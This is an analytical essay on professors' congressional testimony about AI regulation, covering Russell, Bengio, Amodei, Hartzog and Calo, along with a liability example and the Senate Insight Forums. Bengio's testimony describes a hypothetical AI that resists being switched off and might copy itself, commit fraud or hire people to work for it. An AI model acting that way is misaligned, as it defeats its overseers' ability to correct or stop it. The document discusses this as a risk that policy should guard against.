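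He contrasted this with nuclear power. Regulators had once asked designers to show that a reactor would have a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years. The standard later rose to a million years and then to ten million, and designers could meet it because they understood their materials. He said AI was in its infancy by comparison. In the main methods for making chatbots behave, people or the model itself grade its answers, and further training favours the better ones. He called these methods "highly porous" and said reactors built that way would leak all the time and often explode.

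Medicine is a difficult counterexample to Russell's argument that testing is insufficient. Regulators approve some drugs based on trials although nobody fully understands how they work, and Marcus had modelled his own proposal on drug approval. Russell's Go result suggests why trials may be less informative for AI. An AI system can face opponents who look for its weak spots, and its behaviour can change when a user gives it a new goal. Neither happens with a drug. But his argument shows only that testing is insufficient for the most dangerous systems. Tests alone may be adequate evidence that a narrow system doing one job in a controlled setting is safe enough.

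He concluded that the provider should carry the burden of proof, and that if a provider could not meet it, "so be it." In aviation, medicine and even sandwich-making, he wrote, a product has to meet safety criteria before anyone may sell it, and the seller must show that it does.

### Russell's rules

At the hearing, Russell supported licensing, outside testing, a national agency and an international coordinating body, all of which the subcommittee had already discussed. He then added four rules of his own, and his written testimony contains more. Where he did not say who would have to comply, the right-hand column lists whoever would have to act for the rule to work.

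| Rule | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|
| People have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine | Anyone who puts a machine in conversation with the public |
| No algorithm may decide to kill people, above all with nuclear weapons | Armed forces and arms makers; civilian firms too, such as makers of armed security cameras |
| Every system has an off switch that also works on its copies, and the provider must use it if the system copies itself or breaks into other computers | AI providers |
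| Systems that behave unacceptably leave the market, possibly with fines; examples are defaming real people and helping to make biological weapons | AI providers |
| Systems do not reveal secret or proprietary information from their training data | AI providers |
| Providers hold licences, and a register lists hardware, software and possibly large training runs | AI providers and owners of the hardware |
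| Outside researchers can study systems and data | Social media platforms and chatbot companies with large audiences |
| Machine-made content carries a label, and nobody depicts real people in invented events, except in good-faith satire | Makers of generative tools, publishers and platforms |
| Computers run only software that they can verify as safe | Makers of chips, computers and software |

Russell considered the recall rule the most useful. When Hawley asked each witness for one or two priorities, Russell chose that rule and a new agency. He said no government body could match the money going into AI, so the law should redirect the companies' own money. He argued that a company might go out of business if it had to withdraw its product until it could show that the fault would never recur, so it would pay for research into how its systems work or build systems it did understand.

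Russell had written that systems that defame real people "cannot be allowed to remain in the market", and he cited cases in which ChatGPT had defamed an American law professor and an Australian mayor. He also said that nobody could guarantee that a language model would never do so again. Read literally, his rule would have taken ChatGPT off the market immediately, and no senator asked whether he intended that.

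The rule also does little about people who ignore the law. Russell accepted that policing the spread of software is practically impossible, so he proposed that computers should check programs themselves. Most computers now run anything they do not recognise as harmful. He wanted machines to run only software with proof of its safety, and he thought governments could bring this about because only a few factories make advanced chips. He admitted that it would be "a huge lift". It would also give whoever defines "safe" great power over what people can run, although his preferred version is meant to avoid a licensing authority by having each program carry a mathematical proof that the chip can verify.

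### Bengio's shorter timetable

Bengio had previously expected AI to reach human level on most intellectual tasks in a few decades to a century. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he shortened that estimate to between a few years and a couple of decades, and he reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, had shortened theirs too.

ChatGPT led Bengio to revise his estimate of when AI would match human intelligence. He wrote that its underlying method was not revolutionary, but that combining it with huge amounts of data and computing power had produced abilities that surprised him and many other experts. He thought the systems still lacked some of what people use to reason, but based on his own work, he thought researchers might be close to supplying it. He offered no model or formula for the estimate, so it rests on his expert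 judgement, which had recently changed by decades.

Bengio expected systems built on the principles of human intelligence to overtake people at most mental tasks, because computers can learn from many sources at once, copy what they have learned between machines, and run indefinitely. A timetable of about five years worried him most, because scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably need longer to prepare.

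Bengio then distinguished what an AI system can do from what it is trying to do. He compared setting an AI's goal to writing a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so one party can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. He told the senators that getting a machine to pursue what people intend, known as the alignment problem, was unsolved. He saw the same gap between intention and result in a chatbot that insults its user and in a face-recognition system that works poorly on Black people.

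He described three ways in which capable AI could do great harm. People could use it deliberately, for instance to design a pathogen. It could fail by accident, as when a biased system refuses loans to people of colour or a military system misleads its operators during a nuclear alert. The third was loss of control, and he set out how it might happen:

1. Someone gives a very capable system a goal.
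2. The system works out that it cannot achieve the goal if a person turns it off.
3. Staying on becomes one of its aims, although nobody asked for that.
4. Somebody tries to turn it off, and the system resists.

Bengio wrote that this may sound like science fiction but is "sound and real computer science". To show how software could win such a contest, he asked whether it would be impossible for a system that had internet access and a bank account, and could program and break into computers better than any person, to copy itself elsewhere, make money by fraud, or pay people to work for it. He thought nobody could give a strong guarantee that these things were impossible.

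Putting it as a question shifts the burden of proof to those who think AI is safe. A sceptic can agree that each item on the list is possible and still think it unlikely that everything would go wrong together. Bengio conceded that the most extreme risks were very uncertain. He favoured caution because the possible harm was so large, and because designers usually close loopholes only after someone or something has exploited them.

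### Four factors, a treaty and a network of laboratories

Bengio then listed four factors that make capable AI dangerous and that governments can influence. The first is access, meaning who can use powerful systems and under what rules; he pointed out that very few people may fly a passenger jet. The second is alignment. The third is raw intellectual power, which depends on algorithms, computing power and data. The fourth is scope of action, since a system that controls weapons can do more damage than one that controls a building's heating. The list is useful because a government that cannot solve alignment can still limit the other three.

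His national proposals address all four. He wanted licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, and registration of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would document their safety analysis before training, before release and afterwards, so that independent auditors could check it. He proposed making systems with dangerous capabilities illegal under criminal law. He also wanted limits on what capable systems can do online, and a rule restricting social media accounts to people who have proved their identity, ideally in person. He told Klobuchar that the penalties for "counterfeiting humans" should be at least as high as those for counterfeiting money.

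Two of these requests would have restricted researchers like Bengio himself. He had advocated strongly for open-source software throughout his career, but he now wanted to restrict the release of the most capable models, because anyone can cheaply adapt a published model to a harmful purpose. He also asked for ethics boards to review AI research at universities, as they already do in biology and medicine, since a rich bad actor could turn published academic code into something dangerous. Finally, he proposed strict rules or outright bans on highly advanced AI built with methods that risk giving it goals of its own, and named reinforcement learning, or training by reward, as an example. He may not have noticed that this could affect existing chatbots, which companies were already training to be polite with a form of reinforcement learning.

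He wanted an international treaty and a United Nations agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries would agree on minimum safety standards, national regulators would enforce them, and trade barriers would put pressure on countries that stayed out. He said the United States would have to agree on safety rules with China first of all. He supported a single American regulator partly because other governments would need one body to deal with.

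Bengio proposed two kinds of research. Scientists should study AI safety in the open, with as much funding as the world spends on making AI more capable. Separately, a network of highly secure laboratories in several allied countries should develop defences against rogue AI and keep some of the results secret. He wanted non-profit bodies to run the laboratories, to keep defending humanity separate from making money. He wanted several countries involved in case one of them stopped being a democracy while it held power over a superhuman AI. He suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries.

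Asked whether such defences were achievable, Bengio said that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He attributed the figure to "my calculations" but did not present any, at the hearing or in writing. The figure is best read as an expression of his confidence that regulation would help a great deal.

### Amodei's two to three years

Amodei focused on a nearer danger in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). He divided the risks of AI into three groups: those already present, such as bias and misinformation; those two to three years away, mainly misuse of AI in science and engineering; and later risks from autonomous systems, up to a threat to humanity as a whole. He thought the last group was potentially real but too abstract for lawmakers to tackle directly, and advised them to deal with the middle group first, as practice.

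He based his forecast on three trends. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a leading model grew two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that effective computing power grew roughly six- to twentyfold a year.

Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Some steps require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and this scarcity protects the public. The study found that current models could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei expected models to fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He described the findings only in outline and offered senators a private briefing. That is sensible for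 weapons research, but it meant the public could not check his most alarming claim.

He had three requests:

- **Supply chain.** The United States should secure everything from chip-making equipment to the finished models on company servers, and companies such as his should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.
- **Testing.** New models should have to pass safety tests, with outside and government experts involved, at regular points during training and again before release. National security risks would come first, but the tests could also cover bias, privacy and a system's ability to escape control.
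- **Measurement.** Congress should fund the science of testing, mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, because nobody yet knew how to find all of a model's bad behaviour before the public started using it.

Amodei asked for binding rules, as Altman had in May. In his written testimony, he warned of "a substantial slowdown in AI development" if companies could not meet the standards, and said such a slowdown might be necessary. He did not say this aloud, but he did stress speed, telling Hawley that if nothing restrained AI by 2025 or 2026, "we're going to have a really bad time".

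Amodei, who headed an AI company, disagreed with the two professors on other points. Russell and Bengio wanted a new agency, while Amodei did not mind whether a new or an existing body ran the tests. His first priority was America's lead over its adversaries, while Bengio's was international agreement. Amodei's first request would protect the business of American AI companies as well as the public. The larger disagreement was over what counts as proof of safety. Under Amodei's scheme, a model that passed the tests could go on sale, although he admitted that the tests were immature. Russell wanted developers to be able to explain why a system is safe.

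| Witness | Risk stressed | Time frame | Main remedy | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Machines more powerful than people, with objectives nobody knows | No date; the missing breakthroughs are unpredictable | New agency; recall of systems that break basic rules | Provider shows that a system meets safety criteria before selling it |
| Bengio | Loss of control, and deliberate misuse | A few years to a couple of decades | Licences, a treaty, and research on safety and defences | Developer convinces auditors; governments ban powerful systems that are not "convincingly safe" |
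| Amodei | Biological weapons | Two to three years | Secure supply chain, compulsory tests, money for measurement | Developer passes tests; a pass allows release |

### How the senators reacted

Blumenthal, who had called this one of the most distinguished panels he had seen in Congress, adopted the professors' language. He called Russell's alien email "a siren blaring". He already favoured a regulatory agency before the hearing, and he wanted it to research countermeasures against out-of-control AI, one of Bengio's main requests.

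He also told the witnesses he thought they all agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio answered that the uncertainty was large and that it might take a couple of decades. Amodei said truly autonomous systems were more than two to three years off, though perhaps not much more. A day later Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, quoted Bengio's factor of 100 but left out his caution about dates.

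Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Two of the witnesses had signed the letter that asked for a pause, but neither replied, and he moved on to ask which countries were America's closest competitors. Leach reads the remark as a sign that senators had accepted the industry's view of AI as unstoppable, and so gave up on slowing or seriously shaping it. This is only partly right. Blumenthal dismissed a voluntary or general halt and called the pace of development "inexorable", but in the same hearing he proposed licences, independent testing and an enforcement agency, and companies that had to pass a test before release might well have to slow down.

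Hawley feared the companies more than their technology. His nightmare was that two or three corporations would control AI and become governments in their own right. He had Amodei confirm that Google reportedly owned at least 10 percent of Anthropic, and asked whether Google might one day build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said this was not happening at the time and that he could not speak for the future. Hawley also raised a Wall Street Journal report on Kenyan workers, paid between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour on average, who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed less of this work because its models partly train one another.

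When Hawley asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips, Russell said that if it happened tomorrow, "we would be in a huge amount of trouble". Amodei added that moving chip production to the United States would probably take five to seven years, and he expected the dangers of AI to arrive sooner than that. Russell, who had been in China the month before, thought Americans had slightly overstated the Chinese threat. He said Chinese companies had mostly made inferior copies of American systems and were strongest in surveillance technology for state security.

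Amy Klobuchar asked about fake election videos and phone scams that imitate a grandchild's voice. Russell told her that his group had negotiated with a large social media platform for three years over access to its data before the platform backed out. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect musicians from imitation and asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself. He said no. All three witnesses nodded when Blumenthal asked if companies should have to report serious incidents, and Amodei said he saw no conflict between such a requirement and innovation. Several later bills resembled parts of what the panel had asked for.

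### Testing the objections

Leach objects that Russell offered the senators no evidence for his $14 quadrillion figure, and he gave none in his spoken testimony. She also presents the figure as extravagant because it is 222 times the value of the whole US stock market. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the figure represents all the extra income the world would ever receive. By the same method, the $76 trillion the world already produced each year would be worth about $1.5 quadrillion, so Russell was claiming a ninefold gain. Bengio called Russell's calculation plausible the following week in a statement to a federal advisory committee, *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023).

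The figure's real weakness is its premise that AI could do nearly everything people do and that everyone would benefit. But Russell's warning does not depend on the figure. Companies would still have strong reasons to build general-purpose AI if it were worth a hundredth as much, and the control problem would be the same. Leach treats the figure as an example of how witnesses talk up AI's benefits, but Russell went straight from it to Turing's prediction that machines would take control.

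A second objection, which other professors would press on senators later that year, is that talk of future catastrophe distracts Congress from harm that AI does now. It did not keep present harms out of this hearing, where most of the senators' questions were about elections, scams, privacy, copyright and working conditions. Russell's first heading for government action was "urgent regulation to address current problems", and several of his proposed rules, including the right to know and the ban on defamation, applied to products already on sale. Amodei's proposed tests would have covered bias and child safety.

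Some harms did get little attention. Discrimination came up in the opening statements but hardly at all in the questioning. Nobody mentioned AI's energy and water use, which Leach counts among the neglected costs. Russell named bias, disinformation and lost jobs in a single sentence and said he was happy to discuss any of them, but he used most of his five minutes to talk about control. The written testimonies cover all of this more fully, and a member who read only the summaries would have gotten a lopsided picture.

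The third objection is that the timelines were speculative, which the witnesses largely admitted. Bengio told Blumenthal that research "is impossible to predict", and Russell named breakthroughs without predicting when they would come. Russell's Rutherford story is about one expert who was too pessimistic, but AI researchers have a record of being too optimistic. In his 2022 essay, Russell quotes two pioneers who announced in 1957 that machines would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future". His case for acting early still holds, because he argued only that preparing too soon does much less harm than preparing too late. Amodei's case depends more on his timeline, because he asked Congress to act by a deadline.

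By December 2026 the two to three years that Amodei gave had passed, while Bengio's range, which runs into the 2040s, was still open.

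## September 2023 to July 2024: law professors on accountability

On 12 September 2023, seven weeks after Bengio and Russell testified, Blumenthal's subcommittee held its third AI hearing, "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence". Woodrow Hartzog, a Boston University law professor who had studied technology law for a decade, testified alongside Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, and William Dally, chief scientist of NVIDIA, whose chips OpenAI had used to build the forerunner of ChatGPT. Dally had once chaired Stanford's computer science department, but he counts as an industry witness because he spoke for NVIDIA.

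Blumenthal and Hawley had just published a framework for an AI law, with licences and an oversight body, and wanted reactions to it. In July, the professors had mostly discussed how people could keep control of AI, while Hartzog was concerned with how the law could control the companies that build and use it.

### Why Hartzog called the usual remedies half measures

Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, argued that AI policy had so far consisted mostly of industry-led steps. He called these steps half measures because they are necessary but insufficient, and said they can persuade lawmakers that the problem is already solved. At the hearing he named transparency, bias mitigation and ethical principles as half measures, and his written testimony adds individual control over personal data.

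Hartzog agreed that people have a right to know the basis on which AI makes decisions about them, but he argued that disclosure does little for an injured person unless the law also gives them a remedy. Someone who learns that a system is in use may be unable to do anything about it, and a company can disclose so much that nobody finds the damaging part. In May 2023, Marcus had asked for disclosure of training data so that scientists could judge a model's abilities.

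On bias, he argued that mathematicians can define fairness in many ways and that choosing between the definitions is a political decision. He wanted Congress to make it, because companies would choose whatever suited them. He also argued that a fair system can still do harm. Face recognition that works equally well on everyone is a better tool for watching everyone, so accurate systems are "if anything, more dangerous". This argument is convincing for surveillance but not for a system that reads cancer scans, where accuracy is the whole benefit.

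He thought companies could easily publish ethical principles and then abandon them. He wrote that they promise to avoid practices that are not in their business model and keep quiet about the dubious ones that make money. From 30 years of privacy law, he had learned that individual control only lets people choose among options a company designs, and that they end up pressing "I agree". He wanted the law to protect consumers whatever they chose.

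His main evidence was face recognition. Lawmakers and companies had responded to it with transparency, principles, work on bias and requests for consent, while firms collected face images from all over the web. Hawley brought up a database of 10 million faces that Microsoft released in 2016 without the consent of the people in it and withdrew three years later. Face recognition alone can't prove that half measures always fail. Hartzog did not want to drop them, but he thought audits and certifications would work better with firm rules behind them. He makes the same argument with three co-authors in the essay *Against AI Half Measures*.

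Smith told the senators that Hartzog was right and that this was no time for half measures. Senator Mazie Hirono then asked what the phrase could mean for something as widespread as AI. Smith replied that people would have to define it but could surely agree that half measures were not good enough. Near the end of the hearing, Hartzog gave a stricter definition, adding that a half measure "doesn't really disrupt the business model". By that standard, some of Microsoft's own requests were half measures, such as its request that companies bidding for federal contracts attest that they follow a NIST risk management framework.

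### Duties, design rules and bans

Hartzog wanted Congress to impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on companies that build or use AI. American law has long placed such duties on professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who know much more than the people who depend on them. A duty of care would require a company to take reasonable steps to avoid harming its users. A duty of confidentiality would forbid it to pass on what they reveal, and a duty of loyalty would forbid it to serve itself at their expense. Hartzog thought the public would support the duty of loyalty because everyone knows what betrayal feels like. The duties would be non-negotiable, so a company could not escape them through its terms of service.

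Loyalty is the hardest of these to apply. Directors already owe a duty to their company and its shareholders, and Hartzog does not explain in his statement which duty would prevail if that one conflicted with loyalty to users. A court would also have to decide what a user's interests are when, for example, someone wants to spend six hours a day talking to a chatbot.

He also asked Congress to regulate how companies design AI. He rejected the idea that there are "no bad AI systems, only bad AI system users", because every design makes some actions easier. Face recognition makes people easier to watch, and generative AI lowers the value of some kinds of work. In May, IBM's Montgomery had compared AI to a wrench, which needs different rules in different places. Hartzog answered that the maker of a tool is responsible for what the tool makes easy. He pointed to two existing legal theories. Product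 liability law covers defective design, and under consumer protection law a company can be liable for supplying the means for someone else's deception.

Finally, he wanted to ban some practices outright:

- emotion recognition
- unconstrained face recognition, and identifying people from a distance by their bodies in public spaces
- predictive policing
- social scoring
- fully automated hiring and firing

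In his written testimony, he also supported licences as a way to make companies justify a system before they sell it, and suggested that a new agency could coordinate the rules. He wanted more staff and money for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency. He also wanted it to be able to act against "abusive" practices, and to call a practice unfair without having to weigh its costs against its benefits. He asked for legal protection for researchers who look for abuses in AI systems and for employees who report them.

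### Toothpaste and genies

Dally had told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He said the algorithms are public and anyone can send the software around the world at the press of a button. He added that no country or company controls a choke point, and that if Americans could not build models at home, they would build them elsewhere.

Hartzog took the opposite view in his written testimony, arguing that "the toothpaste is never out of the tube" because people design AI systems and can therefore restrict or forbid them. He complained that companies describe innovation as unstoppable when they launch a product and as fragile when someone proposes a rule. He said lawmakers who go straight to guardrails skip the "existential question", by which he meant whether a particular system should exist at all. Witnesses at Blumenthal's July hearing had used similar words about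 human survival.

Dally and Hartzog were partly talking about different things. Dally's argument is strong against any attempt to recall published software, since the settings of even a very large model fit on a USB drive, but it is weaker against Hartzog's bans, most of which apply to organisations that a government can find. Congress does not need to track down every copy of predictive software to forbid federal police from using it. When Ossoff asked how anyone could police small, portable models, Hartzog acknowledged that capturing the entire chain of AI was impossible and said he feared the surveillance needed to attempt it.

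Dally's claim about choke points also suited NVIDIA, which sells chips abroad. In July, Russell had said that only a few factories make advanced chips, and Amodei had asked for tighter security along the whole supply chain. When Blumenthal raised export controls, Dally warned that buyers would turn to foreign chips and programmers would follow. Smith answered that a company should sometimes turn down sales so that nobody can use its technology to abuse people's rights. Hartzog agreed, saying of competition with other countries, "we don't win the race to violate human rights."

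Hartzog was less definite when senators questioned him about his bright lines. Senator John Kennedy asked whether people have a right to know when AI made what they are reading. Dally and Smith said yes in most cases. Hartzog said it depends on the context, but when Kennedy pressed him for a straight answer, he said yes, in many contexts. Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill that day to ban deceptive AI content in elections, and Hartzog told her such prohibitions were critical. Dally called banning AI-generated speech a dangerous precedent and preferred labels. When Blumenthal returned to the subject, Hartzog said that he too was nervous about banning political speech, but that labels alone would be a half measure. He suggested limiting the surveillance-based advertising that helps lies spread.

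### What Microsoft and NVIDIA offered instead

Smith's *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023) divides AI into three layers, each with its own rules. The top layer is applications, such as a bank's system for judging mortgages. Discrimination in lending is already illegal, so Smith wanted regulators to enforce existing law there. The middle layer is models. He thought most needed no new law, but that developers of the most capable ones should need a licence, with safety tests before release and notice to the government of large training runs. The bottom layer is data centres, whose operators would also need licences.

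Smith proposed "safety brakes" that would let people shut down AI that controls things like the power grid. He based the idea on the brake that Elisha Otis invented to catch a falling lift. He also proposed that cloud companies should have to know which customers were using powerful models, at least for sensitive purposes, just as banks must know who their customers are. When Ossoff asked who would hold the licence, Smith compared the developer to Boeing, which needs certification for a new aeroplane before an airline can fly it.

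Hartzog and Smith agreed on licences, a new agency and the need for binding law, but they disagreed about where the danger lies. Smith wanted licences mainly for frontier AI, while most of the practices on Hartzog's list, such as emotion recognition and predictive policing, do not need a frontier model. Smith also told Blumenthal that the riskiest applications should need licences. But a licence permits a practice under conditions, and Hartzog thought some practices would be unsafe under any conditions.

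Dally (2023) wanted AI regulated according to its use. A medical chatbot must already meet FDA requirements, and a lender must obey lending law whether or not it uses AI. He accepted licences for AI services in high-risk fields and lighter rules elsewhere. He dismissed uncontrollable general-purpose AI as "science fiction", arguing that a program can affect only what people connect it to. He said AI can't cause serious harm as long as a person stands between its output and that harm.

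Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true. Dally warned in his written statement that frontier models may have unexpected abilities that are hard to detect, which is a reason to doubt his argument. His argument also depends on companies choosing to keep a person in the loop, and Smith proposed safety brakes because he expected some companies to let AI run critical systems semi-autonomously.

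Hawley asked Smith to raise the minimum age for Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot that had urged Kevin Roose to leave his wife, from 13 to 18. Smith replied that only 20,000 people had access at the time of Roose's conversation and that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day. He said a filter now spots dangerous requests, such as questions about suicide, and the system directs the user to help. He did not want to stop a 14-year-old from getting help with algebra, and he added that technology "does require real users". Hawley said he did not want 13-year-olds to be Microsoft's guinea pigs. When Smith said this was why the framework had a licensing obligation, Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet.

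### Ryan Calo on what AI can infer

Ten months later, on 11 July 2024, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on privacy and AI. His written statement, *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Calo, 2024), lists his occasional work advising companies, his position with a law firm and his seat on the board of the R Street Institute, a think tank. He left these out of his spoken summary.

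Calo argued that AI makes existing privacy problems worse. Developers need huge amounts of data, so companies have a reason to collect everything and keep it indefinitely. AI can also infer intimate facts from ordinary ones. In 2012, the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from changes in their shopping, and researchers have detected postpartum depression from parents' Twitter activity with 83 percent accuracy. Many privacy laws protect sensitive data but not the harmless-looking data from which a company can infer it.

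The third problem is companies' power over their customers. Calo expected companies to use AI to charge each customer the most that person would pay at that moment. He told the committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, that a streaming service could charge him more when it detected that he was flustered and trying to find a film his children would both accept. His evidence was that Uber had once studied whether people would pay higher fares when their phone batteries were low, though this doesn't show that Uber set fares this way. He also described a companion chatbot that flirts with users to get them to pay for a subscription.

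He asked for a national privacy law with three main parts. It would limit the data companies could collect and keep about people, a rule called data minimisation. It would give a company that inferred a sensitive fact the same obligations as one that collected it. It would also forbid companies to misuse data against the people it describes. He did not object to inference itself, and said the same ability to find patterns, applied to medical records, can improve breast cancer treatment. He also wanted Congress to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment.

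Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, argued that heavy regulation protects large companies, which can afford the lawyers. He said the economies of the United States and the European Union were about the same size in 1993, and that the American economy was now nearly 50 percent larger because Washington had left the internet alone. According to the hearing record, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025), Calo said in his opening statement that innovation is pointless if nobody trusts the results, and cited a survey in which 81 percent of Americans expected companies to use AI in ways that would make them uncomfortable. Both arguments are weak, because the two economies differ in many ways besides internet law, and people often keep using services they distrust.

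Cruz wanted a national privacy standard that would give individuals transparency and control over their data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the largest business lobby, told the committee that its own model bill would let people opt out of data collection and have their data deleted. Hartzog had called this approach a half measure the year before. Calo's data minimisation would limit companies whether or not customers took any action.

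### Who pays when a chatbot gives harmful advice

In his testimony, Hartzog asked for "strong liability rules" but did not choose between the main kinds. The choice matters to anyone who is injured. Suppose a developer sells access to its language model, and a start-up uses the model to run a health chatbot. A woman with a fever asks the chatbot how much paracetamol she can take. It gives her a figure that is double the safe daily dose, and she takes that amount and damages her liver.

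| Rule | What decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whether a company failed to take reasonable care | She wins if the start-up never tested the chatbot on doses; she may lose if it tested as carefully as a sensible company would |
| Strict liability | Whether the chatbot's advice caused the injury | She wins, however careful the companies were |
| Product liability for defective design | In many states, whether a safer and practical design was available | She wins if a simple check against a list of maximum doses would have caught the error |
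| Duty of loyalty | Whether the company served itself at her expense | She probably loses, since this was a mistake; she has a good case if the start-up earned a commission on the tablets |
| Approval by an agency | Whether the start-up showed that the chatbot was safe before selling it | The chatbot might never have reached her; if it did, the agency can withdraw it but does not usually compensate her |

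Negligence is the most familiar rule, but a plaintiff would need evidence about the companies' testing, which is in their files. Judges would also have to decide what reasonable care means in an industry with few settled standards. Strict liability avoids both problems and gives companies a reason to prevent every error they can afford to prevent. But careful companies must also pay damages, and they may withdraw chatbots whose advice is usually better than what users would find elsewhere.

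Product liability for defective design fits Hartzog's argument best, because the court examines what the company built. But courts developed this law for physical goods, and a company can argue that software, or advice, is not a product. In a letter to Senate leaders, LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, asked Congress to declare that AI systems are products.

Under any of these rules, the companies could first claim immunity under Section 230. Congress passed that law after a court held that Prodigy, an early online service, was liable as a publisher because it moderated its users' posts. The immunity does not cover a company that helped create or develop the information, even in part. If the chatbot had only displayed a medical website's page, the start-up would have a strong defence. Here the model composed the answer itself, which makes the defence much weaker, though a company could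 argue that the model only rearranged other people's writing.

A coalition letter that the R Street Institute (2023) signed that December says that experts disagreed and that the courts had not yet ruled. Smith's written testimony supports replacing Section 230 with rules better suited to AI, and Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230's protection. The letter opposes that bill because it would also allow claims under state law, and cites a Texas proposal to criminalise telling people how to obtain abortion drugs. Without Section 230, a state could punish a company for accurate advice as well as for plainly harmful advice, such as the wrong dose of paracetamol.

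Law professors kept pressing for change after this period. In written answers to senators in March 2025, Mary Graw Leary of the Catholic University of America described AI chatbots as untested products from an industry with "near de facto absolute immunity". Even without that immunity, the woman would still have to prove her case under one of the rules in the table.

She would also have to decide whom to sue. The start-up chose to offer health advice and could have added a check on doses. The developer trained the model and probably knows more about its errors. Smith wanted each company to be responsible for the layer it controls. The start-up would have to follow existing health law, and the developer would need a licence only if its model was among the most capable. The App Association, which represents small software firms and testified beside Calo, said that whoever has the knowledge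 and ability to reduce the risk should be responsible for it. That could move much of the cost from small firms to the large developers that supply them.

LawAI proposed joint and several liability, under which the woman could collect the full amount from either company. This protects her if the start-up has no money, but the developer may have to pay for its customer's carelessness. LawAI also wanted Congress to consider limiting contracts in which powerful developers make their customers cover such costs.

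Hartzog wanted both courts and agencies to enforce the rules, and the example suggests why. A lawsuit can win compensation for a damaged liver and force a company to hand over its test results, but it comes after the injury, and few people would sue over the small losses that Calo described. Someone who pays three dollars too much for a film because an algorithm detected that he was tired will probably never find out. Only a regulator with access to the company's data is likely to discover the overcharge.

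## September to December 2023: professors in the Senate's closed AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held the first of nine closed AI Insight Forums on 13 September 2023, the day after Hartzog testified in public. He ran them with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They held the last two forums on 6 December and published a "roadmap" for the Senate's committees in May 2024.

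Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow. "By the time we act, AI will have evolved into something new," he said when he announced the forums in June, according to MeriTalk. He did not intend the forums to replace hearings, which continued. The working group wrote in its roadmap that it also held the forums because AI does not fit the jurisdiction of any single committee. The senators wanted to moderate while experts challenged one another.

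The organisers published attendance lists, many participants' written statements, Schumer's prepared remarks and a short summary of each forum. They kept reporters out and released no transcript, so what people said in the room is known only from participants' recollections. Miller (2023) collected many of these in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* for the news site Tech Policy Press.

### Who was in the room

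The working group's official lists have 174 entries for 169 people, five of whom attended twice. The table sorts them by their listed titles, with the exceptions explained below it.

| Forum | University | Companies and trade associations | Unions | Civil society and others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaugural, 13 September | 1 | 19 | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Innovation, 24 October | 6 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 21 |
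| Workforce, 1 November | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| High-impact uses, 1 November | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Elections and democracy, 8 November | 2 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 18 |
| Privacy and liability, 8 November | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Transparency and copyright, 29 November | 1 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| Long-term risk, 6 December | 5 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| National security, 6 December | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| All nine | 23 | 77 | 16 | 58 | 174 |

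Universities supplied 13 percent of the entries, and companies and trade associations supplied 44 percent. "Others" includes state officials, retired officials and professional associations. Nonprofit technology groups such as Mozilla, SeedAI and the Allen Institute for AI count as civil society.

Several cases are doubtful. Max Tegmark counts as a university participant because he is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), although the list names him only as president of the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the pause letter. Alondra Nelson does not count, because her chair is at the Institute for Advanced Study, which is not a university. Two researchers from a Georgetown policy centre count, as do the head of a Princeton laboratory, a Berkeley researcher and a visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Alex Stamos also counts, though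 the official list calls him the former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory and Miller lists him as its director at the time. The Brennan Center has ties to New York University but counts as civil society because it works as an advocacy group.

Three scientists with university ties represented companies and are counted as company participants: Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon for Abridge, Aleksander Madry of MIT for OpenAI and Andrew Ng of Stanford for AI Fund. Of the 23 university participants, 16 were professors or current or former university presidents. Miller, who classified attendees independently, counted 14 academics among 108 attendees after six forums. The table has 16 among 117 for the same six forums.

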